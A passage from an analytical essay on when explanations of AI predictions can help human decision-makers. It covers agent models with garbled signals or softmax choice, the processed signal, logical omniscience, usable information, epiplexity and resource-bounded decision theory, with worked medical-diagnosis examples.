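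Milli and colleagues recovered simple networks, which is consistent with this because their algorithm assumes a known and very restricted kind of model. Their results for deep networks are harder to reconcile with the idea that gradients reveal nothing about complex models.

This is because Günther and colleagues ask only which models the recipient can exclude *with certainty*. A Bayesian also cares how probable the remaining models are. If she thinks a model's gradient at one patient is very likely related to its behaviour at slightly different patients, seeing the gradient will shift her expectations a good deal without excluding any model. Günther and colleagues leave such probabilistic inferences to future work, but their theorems do show that she must get this confidence from something other than the explanation, such as knowing how the developers trained the model.

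### Questions about the model itself

In an audit, the decision is about the model itself. If the physician had to say which of the three rules the model follows, and thought them equally likely, she would have to guess when given only the findings and prediction, and would score 1/3 on average. Adding the SHAP scores would let her identify the rule and score 1.

In one of their experiments, an audit, Guo and colleagues trained one language model on toxic online comments and another on non-toxic ones. For each test comment, they picked one of the two models at random and had it continue the text. The task was to tell whether the chosen model was the one trained on toxic comments.

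The explanations came from a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to represent a model's internal activity as a combination of a few patterns from a large set, here 8,192. Researchers usually call these patterns "features", but they are not features in the sense of X. The language model Qwen3-14B wrote a short description of each pattern, based on texts in which the pattern was highly active. Qwen3-14B also replaced the human judges, answering "yes" or "no" after reading the comment and its continuation, with or without the descriptions. Descriptions of the five most important patterns raised its accuracy by 0.04, while a description of the top pattern alone raised it by 0.00.

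In this task, an ideal agent who has the model's entire input still benefits from seeing its output. Guo and colleagues assigned the comments at random, so the agent can't use a comment alone to predict which model will continue it, and R(X) equals the baseline. The continuation helps the agent identify the model, because a model trained on insults is more likely to produce them. The corollary that R(X, Ŷ) = R(X) fails because the agent can't work out the continuation without knowing which model wrote it.

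The method Guo and colleagues use to estimate benchmark scores can obscure this. It groups cases by explanation and output, subdivides each group by text, and treats the resulting subgroups as the features. Each subgroup therefore also contains information about the output and explanation, so the estimated score for "the features" can exceed the baseline even though the text alone is useless.

The redundancy result does not generally cover the autoencoder's patterns, because they depend on the network's weights as well as on the comment and its continuation. Both models might continue a polite comment with the same polite words while different patterns are active inside them. Suppose that in such cases a pattern related to insults is active 60% of the time in the toxic model and 20% of the time in the other. If the two models are equally likely, the agent's probability that she is dealing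 with the toxic one rises from 0.5 to 0.75 when the pattern is active and falls to 1/3 when it is not. Her score rises from 0.50 to 0.70, which she could not have achieved by studying only the comment and continuation.

However, if the autoencoder always reads the activity of the same reference model, regardless of which of the two models wrote the continuation, its output depends only on the text and is therefore redundant. The appendix describing the experiment mentions a single autoencoder that interprets the comment, but does not specify which model's activity it reads.

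The gain of 0.04 does not settle the question either, because the descriptions may have given Qwen3-14B new information about the model or just pointed it to something in the text. To find out, one could give both models the same comment and continuation and record the patterns in each. If the patterns differ systematically, they contain information that the text does not. If they don't, the descriptions can only have helped Qwen3-14B make better use of the text it already had.

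## How can a redundant explanation help a person who reasons imperfectly?

A physician can have a whole scan on her screen and use only part of it. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding et al., 2024) reviews experiments on such lapses. In the best known, radiologists searched lung scans for nodules, and the last set of images contained a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the 24 radiologists missed it, and eye tracking showed that more than half of those 20 had looked straight at it. In a similar experiment that tested medically important findings, 33 of 50 radiologists failed to report a large breast mass, and 15 missed signs of swollen lymph nodes.

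The redundancy result applies to an agent who uses all the information on the screen. An explanation that tells this agent nothing new may still inform a person who has taken in less of it.

### The processed signal

The *processed signal*, T, is the part of the displayed information that a person actually takes in and uses. To find out what an explanation is worth to her, we can put T in place of the features and prediction in the direct proof:

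$$p(s \mid t, z) = p(s \mid t) \times \frac{p(z \mid t, s)}{p(z \mid t)}$$

For the ideal agent the fraction was 1, because the explanation depends only on the features and the prediction (and perhaps on chance). But Z need not be a function of T. If a physician has noticed only part of each record, two patients can look the same to her and still have different explanations. If the sick patients in a group that looks the same to her get a certain explanation more often than the healthy ones, that explanation gives her evidence that a patient is sick.

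Suppose the physician in the small case can see both findings but notices only x1. When x1 is present, she puts the probability of disease at 0.6. Half of the patients with x1 get the explanation "x2", but three quarters of those with the disease do, because the disease is three times as common with both findings as with x1 alone. The explanation "x2" therefore multiplies her probability by 0.75/0.5 = 1.5, raising it from 0.6 to 0.9. The explanation "x1" lowers it to 0.3.

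She scores 0.70 on her own, 0.70 with the prediction, and 0.80 with the explanation. These scores match those of the physician who had no access to x2, because the calculation is the same whether x2 was missing from the record or was overlooked on the screen. Unlike that physician, she could also have reached 0.80 by looking at the record again.

The gain has a limit:

$$R(T) \;\le\; R(T, Z) \;\le\; R(X, \hat{Y})$$

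The left inequality is Good's theorem. The right one holds because T and Z depend on the state only through the features and the prediction, so the pair (T, Z) is a garbling of the features and the prediction. An explanation can therefore recover at most what the person lost by not processing the rest of the display. In the small case, that loss was 0.10, and the explanation recovers all of it.

Z can also be informative given T but useless for the decision, as it is for a physician who notices only x2. When x2 is absent, she learns from the explanation whether the probability is 0.3 or 0.1, but she answers "no disease" either way.

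Both inequalities assume that she uses T and Z as a Bayesian would. The left one also assumes that she adds the explanation to what she had already noticed. If reading it uses up the attention she would have given to x1, she ends up with Z alone. The ideal agent scores 0.70 with Z alone, so she has gained nothing.

People do seem to make such exchanges. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 20 undergraduates to think aloud while predicting an AI's output, such as whether it would classify a wine as high or low quality. Each case had only five attributes, but without an explanation the students picked out a few that seemed to matter and ignored the others. When they saw importance scores, some focused on the attributes with the largest scores in that case and tried to remember similar cases. Others looked for patterns in the scores and stopped looking at the attributes' values.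 One student's rule was that if vinegar taint was more important than alcohol, the wine was "type 1".

A person who looks where the importance scores are largest can process more of the signal, but a person who reads only the scores uses them in place of the signal. The students were predicting the AI's output rather than the wine's true quality, so their remarks are evidence of how people read importance scores, not of whether the scores improve decisions.

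### The misinformed agent

Guo and colleagues describe two agents who fall short of the ideal, and they changed their description of one between versions of their paper. The *misinformed agent* has worse beliefs than the ideal agent but always takes the best action given those beliefs.

In the 2025 version, her probability estimate is the correct probability plus a normally distributed random error. She can base this estimate on the features or on the explanation, and Guo and colleagues assume that her errors are smaller when she uses the explanation. She would then be choosing between the features, which are more detailed, and the explanation, which she interprets more accurately.

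Suppose that in the small case her errors have a standard deviation of 0.4 when she works from the features and 0.1 when she works from the explanation. She then scores 0.675 with the features and 0.682 with the explanation, while an ideal agent would score 0.80 and 0.70. She does better with the explanation only because her errors are smaller when she uses it. If the standard deviation were 0.4 for both, she would score 0.597 with the explanation.

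Adding a normal error of this size to a correct probability of 0.1 gives a negative number about 40% of the time. This doesn't visibly affect her diagnosis, because she answers "no disease". But if her "probability" of disease is −0.1, she expects a utility of 1.1 from a diagnosis that can be worth at most 1. No signal could lead a Bayesian to such a belief, so results about the value of signals, including Blackwell's theorem, don't apply to her.

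Normally distributed errors also fit people's estimates poorly. *Noise in Cognition* calls them a reasonable starting point, but describes a task in which participants repeatedly estimated how common certain shapes were on a screen. Answers near 0.5 varied most, and a binomial distribution described the variation well. We would expect this pattern if someone recalled a handful of similar cases and reported what share had the property in question, a number that is always between 0 and 1.

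Another repair is to add the error to the log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and then convert back to a probability. *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating* uses this method to represent people's imprecise grasp of their prior beliefs. An error of one unit in either direction moves a probability of 0.5 to 0.27 or 0.73, but moves 0.1 only to 0.04 or 0.23. The result always stays between 0 and 1, and the errors are largest near 0.5.

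Guo and colleagues dropped the error term in the revision they published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. The misinformed agent now receives a garbling of the features, produced by a rule Γ, and updates correctly on it.

The physician who notices only x1 is an agent of this kind, with a Γ that deletes x2. Γ can also represent misreading. Suppose she always reads x1 correctly but misreads x2 for 20% of patients, whether or not they are ill. If she accounts for this error rate, she scores 0.74. With the explanation, she can work out x2 from x1 and the finding named in the explanation, so she scores 0.80 again. If she misread x2 more than a third of the time, her reading would be too unreliable to change any diagnosis, and without the explanation she would score 0.70, the same as if she had not looked at x2.

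The revision makes Blackwell's theorem applicable, but it also changes the kind of person the model describes. The agent in the 2025 version is unaware of her own errors. If they are large enough, she does worse than someone who never looks at the patient. With a standard deviation of 1, for example, she scores 0.58 against a baseline of 0.60. The agent in the revision knows how reliable her impressions are. When she puts the probability at 0.6, 60% of such patients do have the disease, so she is better described as underinformed than misinformed. She can never fall below the baseline, and an explanation can never lower her score as long as she takes it in without losing other information. The revised model can therefore show how an explanation helps, but not how one does harm.

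### The misoptimizing agent

The *misoptimizing agent* knows the correct probability of disease for every patient and still sometimes gives the wrong diagnosis, perhaps because she is short of time. Guo and colleagues represent this with a softmax rule, under which better actions are more likely but not certain. For the diagnosis, with p as the probability of disease,

$$P(\text{answers "disease"}) = \frac{e^{p/\tau}}{e^{p/\tau} + e^{(1-p)/\tau}}$$

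The temperature τ sets how erratic she is. Near 0 she almost always chooses the better diagnosis, and at very high temperatures she chooses almost at random. At a temperature of 0.5, she gives the worse diagnosis to 17% of patients with neither or both findings, and to 31% of patients with exactly one, because the decision is closer for them. Her score is then 0.671 instead of 0.80.

She might do better by giving the prediction some weight. Guo and colleagues suggest the rule

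$$a(v) = a^{\text{own}}(v)\; p(\hat{y} \ne s \mid \hat{y}, z) \;+\; \hat{y}\; p(\hat{y} = s \mid \hat{y}, z)$$

For a yes-or-no diagnosis, the formula makes most sense in terms of probabilities. She adopts the prediction with a probability equal to its chance of being right, and otherwise keeps her own choice. The explanation helps her estimate that chance because she can compare the model's use of the features with her own.

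In the small case, we can give her the exact chance that each prediction is right. Without the explanation, "no disease" is right 90% of the time and "disease" is right 50% of the time. With the explanation, she can divide the "disease" predictions into those explained by "x1", which are right 30% of the time, and those explained by "x2", which are right 60%.

| Findings | Correct on her own | Weight on prediction alone | Correct | Weight with explanation | Correct |
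|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.766 | 0.9 | 0.887 | 0.9 | 0.887 |
| x1 only | 0.576 | 0.5 | 0.438 | 0.3 | 0.493 |
| x2 only | 0.576 | 0.5 | 0.438 | 0.6 | 0.410 |
| both | 0.766 | 0.5 | 0.833 | 0.6 | 0.846 |
| **all patients** | **0.671** | | **0.649** | | **0.659** |

Blending in the model's prediction lowers her score from 0.671 to 0.649. It helps with patients who have neither or both findings, because the model is right for 90% of them and she is right for 77%. But the model is right for only 30% of patients with one finding, and she adopts its prediction for half of them.

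The explanation brings her back to 0.659. All the improvement comes from patients with x1 alone, for whom she now trusts the prediction less. The explanation "x2" makes her trust the prediction more, which is right for patients with both findings but wrong for those with x2 alone. She does slightly worse on these two groups combined.

An experiment that compared only the two blended scores would correctly show that the explanation helps. But she would do better still by ignoring this model and its explanations. Even if adding an explanation to a prediction helps people, that isn't evidence that they do better with both than with neither.

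How bad the blend is depends on how erratic she is:

| Temperature | Ignores the model | Blends in the prediction | Blends, with the explanation | Blends, with SHAP scores for both findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 0.800 | 0.700 | 0.710 | 0.740 |
| 0.5 | 0.671 | 0.649 | 0.659 | 0.690 |
| 1 | 0.596 | 0.623 | 0.635 | 0.671 |

At a temperature of 1, her own choices are so unreliable that even this model is worth consulting. With the explanation, blending does better than ignoring the model above a temperature of about 0.58. Guo and colleagues write the softmax without a temperature, which is equivalent to setting it to 1, but the effect of a given temperature depends on the size of the payoffs. Raising the value of a correct diagnosis from 1 to 2 would change her behaviour as much as halving her temperature, but it would not change an ideal agent's behaviour.

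The last column shows what she could gain from a more detailed explanation. This model's SHAP scores differ across the four combinations of findings, so they separate patients with x2 alone from those with both. Her weights are then 0.9 for patients with neither or both findings and 0.3 for the rest. At a temperature of 0.5, she does better with the model than without it.

By assumption, however, the misoptimizing agent already knows the correct probability of disease given the features. She therefore knows that a patient with x1 alone has a 30% chance of disease, so a prediction of "disease" for that patient has a 30% chance of being right. If she used this knowledge to set her weights, she would score 0.690 without any explanation. The explanation helps only because, under the rule, she judges the prediction by Ŷ and Z and ignores the rest of what she knows. A hurried physician may well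 behave this way, but this is a limitation beyond the random choice of actions that defines the agent.

The blending rule is also poor, because following a source half the time is not the best way to use one that is right half the time. She could instead accept every prediction of "no disease" and otherwise rely on her own choice. At a temperature of 0.5, this rule scores 0.704 without any explanation, which is more than any of the blends, so in this example a better rule for using the prediction helps her more than a better explanation of it.

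### Errors that neither agent makes

Hullman and colleagues divide the gap between a person's performance and the ideal agent's into four losses. *Prior loss* comes from starting with the wrong beliefs, *receiver loss* from failing to extract the information in a signal, *updating loss* from drawing the wrong conclusion from that information, and *optimization loss* from choosing badly given one's conclusions. People may also misunderstand the task, which can add to any of these losses. The revised misinformed agent has only receiver loss, and the misoptimizing agent has optimization loss but no updating loss.

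Yet such mistakes may be common. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* (Brunyé, Drew and colleagues, 2019) describes an early study by Kundel and Nodine of radiologists who missed lung nodules on X-rays. In about 30% of the errors, the radiologist never looked at the nodule. In another 25%, the radiologist looked at it for less than 600 milliseconds, which Kundel and Nodine took to mean that the radiologist had not recognised it. In the remaining 45%, the radiologist looked at it for longer, and Kundel and Nodine concluded that the radiologist had recognised the nodule but had not connected it with the criteria for a diagnosis.

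The first 55% fit the misinformed agent well, since the nodule never became part of the processed signal. Highlighting the right spot is an obvious remedy for these errors. The other 45% resemble optimization loss but don't match it, because the misoptimizing agent would have known exactly how probable disease was, while someone who sees a nodule and doesn't realise what it implies has the wrong probability. A highlight would show her a nodule she has already seen. The percentages are approximate, because the 600-millisecond cut-off is only a rough guide to what went on in a radiologist's mind.

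People can also update incorrectly by neglecting the overlap between their own evidence and the model's. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) summarises a study by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and neglected the dependence between the predictions and their own information.

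A physician who notices only x1 could easily make the second mistake. Suppose she gives a patient with x1 a 0.6 probability of disease and then sees the model predict "disease". Among all patients, this prediction is 1.5 times as likely for the sick as for the healthy. If she counts it as separate evidence, her odds rise from 1.5 to 2.25 and her probability from 0.6 to 0.69. But the model predicts disease for *every* patient with x1, so the prediction should not have changed her probability. She would still give the right diagnosis, but she would wrongly give a treatment that is worthwhile only above a probability of 0.65.

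In *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, this neglect is why an informative AI signal can make a person's decisions worse. Decisions also get worse in the small case, but the fall from 0.671 to 0.649 has a different cause. The agent there has no false beliefs about the overlap, but she combines the prediction with her own choice using a rule that ignores the overlap.

Wrong beliefs and wrong choices have different remedies, so it is useful to tell them apart. Hullman, in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, recommends asking people for their probabilities as well as their decisions. For a patient with both findings, the physician who notices only x1 would report 0.6, while the misoptimizing agent would report 0.9 but still answer "no disease" 17% of the time. Drawing attention to x2 would help the physician. The misoptimizing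 agent has already seen x2 and would gain more from a reminder to diagnose disease whenever her probability is above one half.

### Are explanations easier to use than features?

Both models depend on the assumption that people need less mental effort to use the relationship between the explanation and the state than the relationship between the features and the state. Guo and colleagues call this "an implicit assumption" behind presenting explanations, but they do not derive it. In the 2025 version, the assumption appears as the smaller error. The revision states it only in words, since the equation for the misinformed agent has no term for mental effort.

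The assumption is plausible for a highlighted patch on a crowded scan but less so for a list of importance scores. Guo and colleagues give LIME and SHAP as examples of methods that may reduce the effort of arriving at p(s | ŷ, z), but the scores do not contain this probability. To get from the explanation "x2" to 0.6, the physician has to know how often patients with that explanation are ill. The calculations above assumed she knew this. A real physician has years of experience with symptoms but perhaps none with SHAP scores. Some students in the study by Bin Rawshan and colleagues found the explanations confusing and went back to judging by the attributes alone.

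Explanations also take time. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, asked 283 people online to predict which university students would drop out. Participants first decided for themselves, then saw an AI's suggestion, with or without an explanation, and decided again. Compared with a suggestion alone, highlights in the data table made the second decision take 1.9 times as long. A bar chart with the same information made it take 3.2 times as long, and a written text 4.0 times. The added time therefore depends heavily on the format, which the signal Z in the models leaves out because a chart and a paragraph with the same scores are the same signal to an ideal agent.

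Many participants put little effort into reading the explanations, spending less than five seconds on them in 44.8% of cases. In one explanation, Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction to choose the clearly wrong option, and 87% of participants who had passed an ordinary attention check did not follow it. The AI had agreed with everyone's first choice in that case, so they had little reason to read on. Across the whole study, people took only about half as long over the second decision when the AI agreed with them.

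These times do not show whether explanations take less effort to use than features, because the participants had already studied the data before they saw any explanation. A direct test would measure how long people need to reach a given accuracy from each source alone. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) begins to replace the assumption with a theory in which users weigh the effort of understanding an explanation against the likely gain in decision quality. The theory does not assume that one style of explanation is better than another. In such models people choose what to attend to, whereas Guo and her co-authors fix in advance what the misinformed agent takes in.

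Guo and colleagues also assume that both agents will change their strategy only if their own understanding of the features supports the change, which excludes an uninformed agent who has no such understanding. But the equations do not specify how strong that support must be. The 2025 version suggests that the misinformed agent might accept what an explanation implies unless it obviously contradicts her own view, for example because she was already certain. A physician who applied this weak standard would accept a misleading explanation almost as readily as a good one.

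## How can processing data that people already have give them new information?

People can know a set of facts without seeing what follows from them. Pomerance (1996), in *A Tale of Two Sieves*, recalls a school mathematics contest in which he had five minutes to factor 8,051. He could have tried every possible divisor up to the square root, about 90, but he spent a couple of minutes looking for a trick, started dividing too late and failed to solve it. The trick was to notice that 8,051 is 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7)(90 + 7), or 83 × 97.

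The number 8,051 determines its factors, 83 and 97, just as the features and the prediction determine an explanation. An ideal agent who sees the number therefore gains nothing from also seeing the factors. A pupil who tries dividing by the prime numbers in order needs 23 divisions to find 83, but if someone shows her both factors, she can confirm them with one multiplication.

### Logical omniscience

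The ideal agent doesn't need the factors because her computation takes no time or resources. This assumption comes from probability theory, in which every mathematical truth has a probability of 1 and no statement is more probable than any of its consequences. An agent who obeys these rules knows everything that follows from what she knows, a problem philosophers call *logical omniscience*. *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (Hacking, 1967) gives the example of someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with the theory, she would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize.

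One defence of the rules of probability is that people who break them will accept bets that are certain to lose. Suppose a pupil has checked only that 2, 3 and 5 do not divide 8,051. About two in five numbers this size that pass those checks are prime, so she gives it a 40% chance of being prime and pays $40 for a ticket worth $100 if it is. She is certain to lose, but a bookmaker can know this only if he has worked out that 8,051 is not prime. Hacking therefore proposed a weaker requirement, that a person's probabilities be consistent only across the possibilities she has not yet ruled out. She may then change them after doing arithmetic, without any new evidence.

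In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discusses a related example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Many people can quickly confirm that 43 × 37 = 1,591 but would struggle to find the prime factors of 1,591. The two answers have the same content, so it is unclear whether these people "know" the factors. Aaronson suggests that knowing something is often more like having a method that answers a range of questions in a reasonable time. Similarly, the physician may not have time to search a whole scan for nodules but may be able to judge whether one highlighted shadow is a nodule.

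Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, compare four ways to represent knowledge without this assumption. The first three are to list the sentences a person knows, to restrict her knowledge to things she is aware of, and to count only what her own algorithm can work out. The fourth is to include "impossible worlds", in which a mathematical falsehood such as "8,051 is prime" holds. These worlds represent possibilities she has not yet ruled out.

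### Answers that are easy to check

Complexity theorists call information like the factors a *certificate*. A certificate is a short piece of extra data that lets a program confirm a "yes" answer quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a certificate. For example, the number 83 is a certificate for the question "Does 8,051 have a factor between 2 and 89?"

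The work saved grows quickly with the length of the number. Every two extra digits make trial division take about ten times as long but add little work to multiplication. Pomerance mentions a 129-digit number that a 1970s magazine column estimated would be safe from factoring for 40 quadrillion years. His quadratic sieve, a better method, factored it in 1994, but checking the result still took far less work than finding it. Aaronson notes that factoring seems to be hard for both people and ordinary computers, though computers have an advantage.

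A certificate is useful only to someone who would otherwise have to do the work. A pupil with a pencil needs the factors 83 and 97 to establish that 8,051 is composite, but a computer doesn't, because it can quickly test whether a number is prime without finding any factors.

People also do not need to trust a certificate's source, because a false certificate fails the check. A highlighted nodule is close to a certificate if the physician can recognise a nodule when she looks at it, although the highlight does not show that the rest of the scan is clear. A SHAP score is less like a certificate because nothing in the patient's record confirms or refutes it. Whether people can verify AI advice varies from task to task.

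### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, measure how much information a limited predictor can get from a signal. They begin with a set 𝒱 of permitted predictors. Each predictor f turns an observation x into a probability for each possible state, written f[x], and also has a forecast f[∅] for when there is no observation. The set must allow predictors to ignore what they observe. The uncertainty that remains after observing X is the average loss of the best permitted predictor:

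$$H_{\mathcal V}(S \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal V} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[X](S)\right]$$

The usable information is the reduction in this loss:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X \to S) = H_{\mathcal V}(S \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal V}(S \mid X)$$

If 𝒱 contains every possible predictor, 𝒱-information equals ordinary mutual information, and by the data processing inequality an explanation computed from the data can't add any. With a smaller set of predictors, the inequality can fail, so an explanation can add information.

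For a simple example, take a disease that patients have exactly when one of two findings is present without the other. Then s = x1 XOR x2, where XOR ("exclusive or") is 1 if the two inputs differ and 0 if they are the same. All four combinations of findings are equally common. The permitted predictors are linear, which means that they compute the log-odds of disease as a weighted sum:

$$\ell = w_0 + w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$$

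Half of all patients have the disease, so the loss without any observation is 1 bit. With both findings, the loss is log₂(1 + e^ℓ) for a healthy patient and log₂(1 + e^−ℓ) for a sick one. Healthy patients have either neither finding or both, so their two values of ℓ add up to 2w₀ + w₁ + w₂. Sick patients have exactly one finding, and their two values have the same sum. The four exponents (ℓ for the healthy and −ℓ for the sick) therefore add up to zero. Since log₂(1 + e^m) is convex in m, its average over these four values is at least its value at m = 0, which is 1. No choice of weights reduces the loss below 1 bit, so the usable information in the two findings is zero.

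Now a program adds a third input, z = x1 XOR x2, using only the two findings that the predictor already had. A linear predictor can set ℓ = w(z − ½), which gives every patient a loss of log₂(1 + e^(−w/2)). As w grows, the loss approaches zero, so the usable information is one bit.

| Input | Bits for an unlimited predictor | Bits for a linear predictor |
|---|---|---|
| x1 and x2 | 1 | 0 |
| Whether the findings differ (XOR) | 1 | 1 |
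| Whether both are present (AND) | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| x1, x2 and whether both are present | 1 | 1 |
| x1, x2 and a second copy of x1 | 1 | 0 |

An explanation can help without containing the answer. If a linear predictor has both findings, x1 and x2, and is also given their AND (whether both are present), it can compute x1 + x2 − 2·AND, which is the XOR. On its own, the AND provides only 0.31 bits about the XOR. A second copy of x1 is also computed from the features, but it adds nothing.

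Xu and colleagues give encrypted text as a more realistic example. Anyone with the public key and unlimited computation could recover the original text, so both versions have the same mutual information with any label, such as the topic. But the encrypted version contains almost no usable information for a reader or an ordinary language-processing program. Decryption creates usable information and encryption destroys it, although both are deterministic. A program that encrypted an explanation meant for a physician would leave the ideal agent's score unchanged but make the explanation useless to the physician.

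These examples prove that a redundant explanation *can* inform a limited reasoner. How much it adds depends on the reasoner's limits. In the small case from the first section, the explanation adds little for a linear predictor. Without it, the predictor fits probabilities of about 0.05, 0.35 and 0.85 for patients with no, one and two findings, where the correct ones are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9. This gives it 0.28 of the 0.30 bits in the features. With the explanation as an extra input, it can fit all four groups exactly and obtain the rest. But its score stays at 0.80, because its diagnoses were already the best ones.

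This measure can be estimated from data. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the estimation error that shrinks as the sample grows, provided the set of predictors is not too flexible. But applying the measure to physicians would require specifying which rules they are able to use, and no one has a good list. The definition also assumes that the reasoner uses the best permitted rule. In the XOR example, the linear predictor gives z a large positive weight from the start, whereas a physician who sees z for the first time has to learn what it means.

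### Information created by computation

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, similarly criticise usable information because the set 𝒱 can limit a predictor's running time but does not account for the time needed to find that predictor. They are mainly interested in how much a machine learning system can learn from a dataset.

Their definitions are easiest to understand as a problem of sending a dataset D in as few bits as possible. The sender first transmits a program P that assigns a probability to every possible dataset. She then transmits D in a code suited to those probabilities, which takes about log₂(1/P(D)) bits. The program must run within a time limit T, and she chooses the one that gives the shortest message on average:

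$$P^* = \arg\min_{P \in \mathcal{P}_T} \left\{ |P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(D)}\right] \right\}$$

The length of the best program, |P\*|, is the *epiplexity* of the data. It measures the structure that an observer with this time limit can find. The expected length of the second part is the *time-bounded entropy*, which measures what still looks random to that observer. A string of coin tosses has high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, because a very short program ("all strings are equally likely") describes it as well as any other. A string that alternates between 0 and 1 has little of either.

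Finzi and colleagues prove that a deterministic program can greatly increase time-bounded entropy. A pseudorandom generator stretches a random seed of k bits into a longer string of n bits that no polynomial-time test can reliably distinguish from coin tosses. The string has at most k bits of ordinary entropy, since the seed determines it, but its time-bounded entropy, which is its entropy for observers limited to polynomial time, is close to n bits.

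This result is less encouraging for explanations than it may seem, because the new information is noise. Finzi and colleagues show that the string has almost no epiplexity. To help a physician, someone would have to make less of the data look random to her.

A theorem about one-way permutations is more relevant. Such a function maps each n-bit string a to its own n-bit string b, and is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Since b determines a, an observer with unlimited computing power who has b learns nothing from seeing a. Finzi and colleagues show that, for a polynomial-time observer, predicting b and then a leaves more total entropy than predicting a and then b, by an amount that grows faster than log n. Both strings look uniformly random on their own, so the difference must come from the difficulty of recovering a from b. Seeing a therefore gives this observer new information even though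 b determines a, as seeing the factors did for the pupil.

Both theorems assume that functions of this kind exist. Cryptographers rely on this, but nobody has proved it. A proof would also show that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems whose answers are easy to check cannot be solved quickly.

Finzi and colleagues trained language models on cellular automata. Each automaton was a row of 64 cells, and a fixed rule repeatedly updated every cell based on its own value and those of its two neighbours. The models had to predict the row after 48 updates from the starting row, which fully determines the result. They quickly learned to do this for rule 15, which behaves periodically. They made no progress on rule 30, which is chaotic, so its data had high time-bounded entropy and little epiplexity. Rule 54 was intermediate, as the models improved steadily and the data had high epiplexity. The three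 programs are almost equally short and require the same amount of computation, but only rule 54 produced much that the models could learn gradually.

In another experiment, with rule 54, a model with enough computing power did best by applying the rule step by step. With less computing power, predicting the final row directly worked better, and the estimated epiplexity was higher. Finzi and colleagues think these models had learned about moving patterns and what happens when the patterns collide. An observer who can simulate every cell doesn't need these concepts. This may be the best analogy here for an explanation that describes a scan in terms of "nodules" instead of pixels, although the evidence comes from neural networks rather than people.

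The order of the data also mattered. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games written either as the moves followed by the final position, or as the position followed by the moves. The second order had both higher time-bounded entropy and higher epiplexity. After further training, models that had learned from the second order solved chess puzzles about as well as the others and were better at judging which side was ahead. But they stress that epiplexity measures how much structure a model learns, whether or not that structure is relevant to a given task. Similarly, what a physician learns about the predictive model from an explanation may or may not be relevant to a given decision.

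### When computation has a price

Neither measure includes a decision or its payoffs. Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, add computation to decision theory directly. Their agent chooses an algorithm instead of an action, and her utility depends on both the result and the cost of running the algorithm. The value of a piece of information q then has the same form as the ordinary value of information, with algorithms M in place of actions:

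$$\mathbb{E}_q\left[\sup_{M} \mathbb{E}[u_M \mid q]\right] - \sup_{M} \mathbb{E}[u_M]$$

Halpern and Pass describe a bet on whether a number is prime. A correct answer wins $1,000, a wrong one loses $1,000, and passing earns $1. If the number is 8,051, one of two trivial programs, "always answer prime" and "always answer composite", gives the correct answer instantly, but the bettor doesn't know which. Halpern and Pass represent her uncertainty with impossible worlds, so she can assign a 40% probability to the number being prime.

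If she guesses "composite", she expects 0.6 × $1,000 − 0.4 × $1,000 = $200. If she values the effort of a full search at c dollars, searching is worth $1,000 − c. A reliable assistant who shows her the factors or reports that there are none lets her earn almost the full $1,000. The assistant is therefore worth c when c is below $800, and $800 when c is higher, since without help she would then guess instead of searching. For the ideal agent, c is zero, so the assistant is worth nothing.

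Halpern and Pass's main example is a safe that contains a secret worth $1,000,000. The combination has 40 binary digits, and there is time for 2²⁰ attempts, or about a million. The chance of opening the safe is about one in a million, so trying is worth about $0.95. Someone who learns the first 20 digits can try every remaining combination and is certain to succeed. The digits do not change her probabilities for the secret itself, so Halpern and Pass conclude that a standard calculation would assign the digits no value. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (2013) applies the same reasoning to buying a more powerful computer.

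The factors are a better comparison for an explanation than the safe's digits, because nothing the person already has determines those digits. Even an ideal agent could not deduce them, and she could open the safe without being told them only because trying combinations takes her no time or effort.

Halpern and Pass also study zero-knowledge proofs, in which one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. They prove that, for someone who already knows the statement is true, taking part is worth no more than having a suitably faster computer. Similarly, a redundant explanation can only replace work that the recipient could in principle have done herself.

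Using information can also take more effort than the information is worth. In another of their examples, a person wins 100 if she guesses a number between 1 and 100, so a blind guess is worth 1. An informant will tell her the number only if she first factors the product of two large primes. If computation took no effort, the offer would be worth 99. If factoring takes too much effort, the offer is worth nothing, because she will not attempt it. A physician may ignore a page of importance scores for the same reason.

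The formula doesn't count all of this computation. In the formula, the agent chooses the best algorithm after she receives the information, and choosing takes no computation. She also needs to know how likely each algorithm is to give the right answer, and Halpern and Pass acknowledge that calculating this takes computation too. For a physician new to SHAP, these steps may be most of the work.

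## What changes when attention is costly and people choose where to look?

Unlike the misinformed agent, a real physician has some control over how much of a record she takes in. She may glance at one scan and spend ten minutes on the next, depending on what is at stake and what she expects to find. The theory of *rational inattention*, which the economist Christopher Sims introduced in 2003, treats this choice as a decision like any other. In *Rational Inattention*, Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2023) describe people as unable to process all the information available to them but able to choose which pieces to attend to.

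### Paying for attention

In the standard version, a person chooses her processed signal T to maximise

$$R(T) - \lambda\,\big[H(X) - \mathbb{E}\,H(X \mid T)\big]$$

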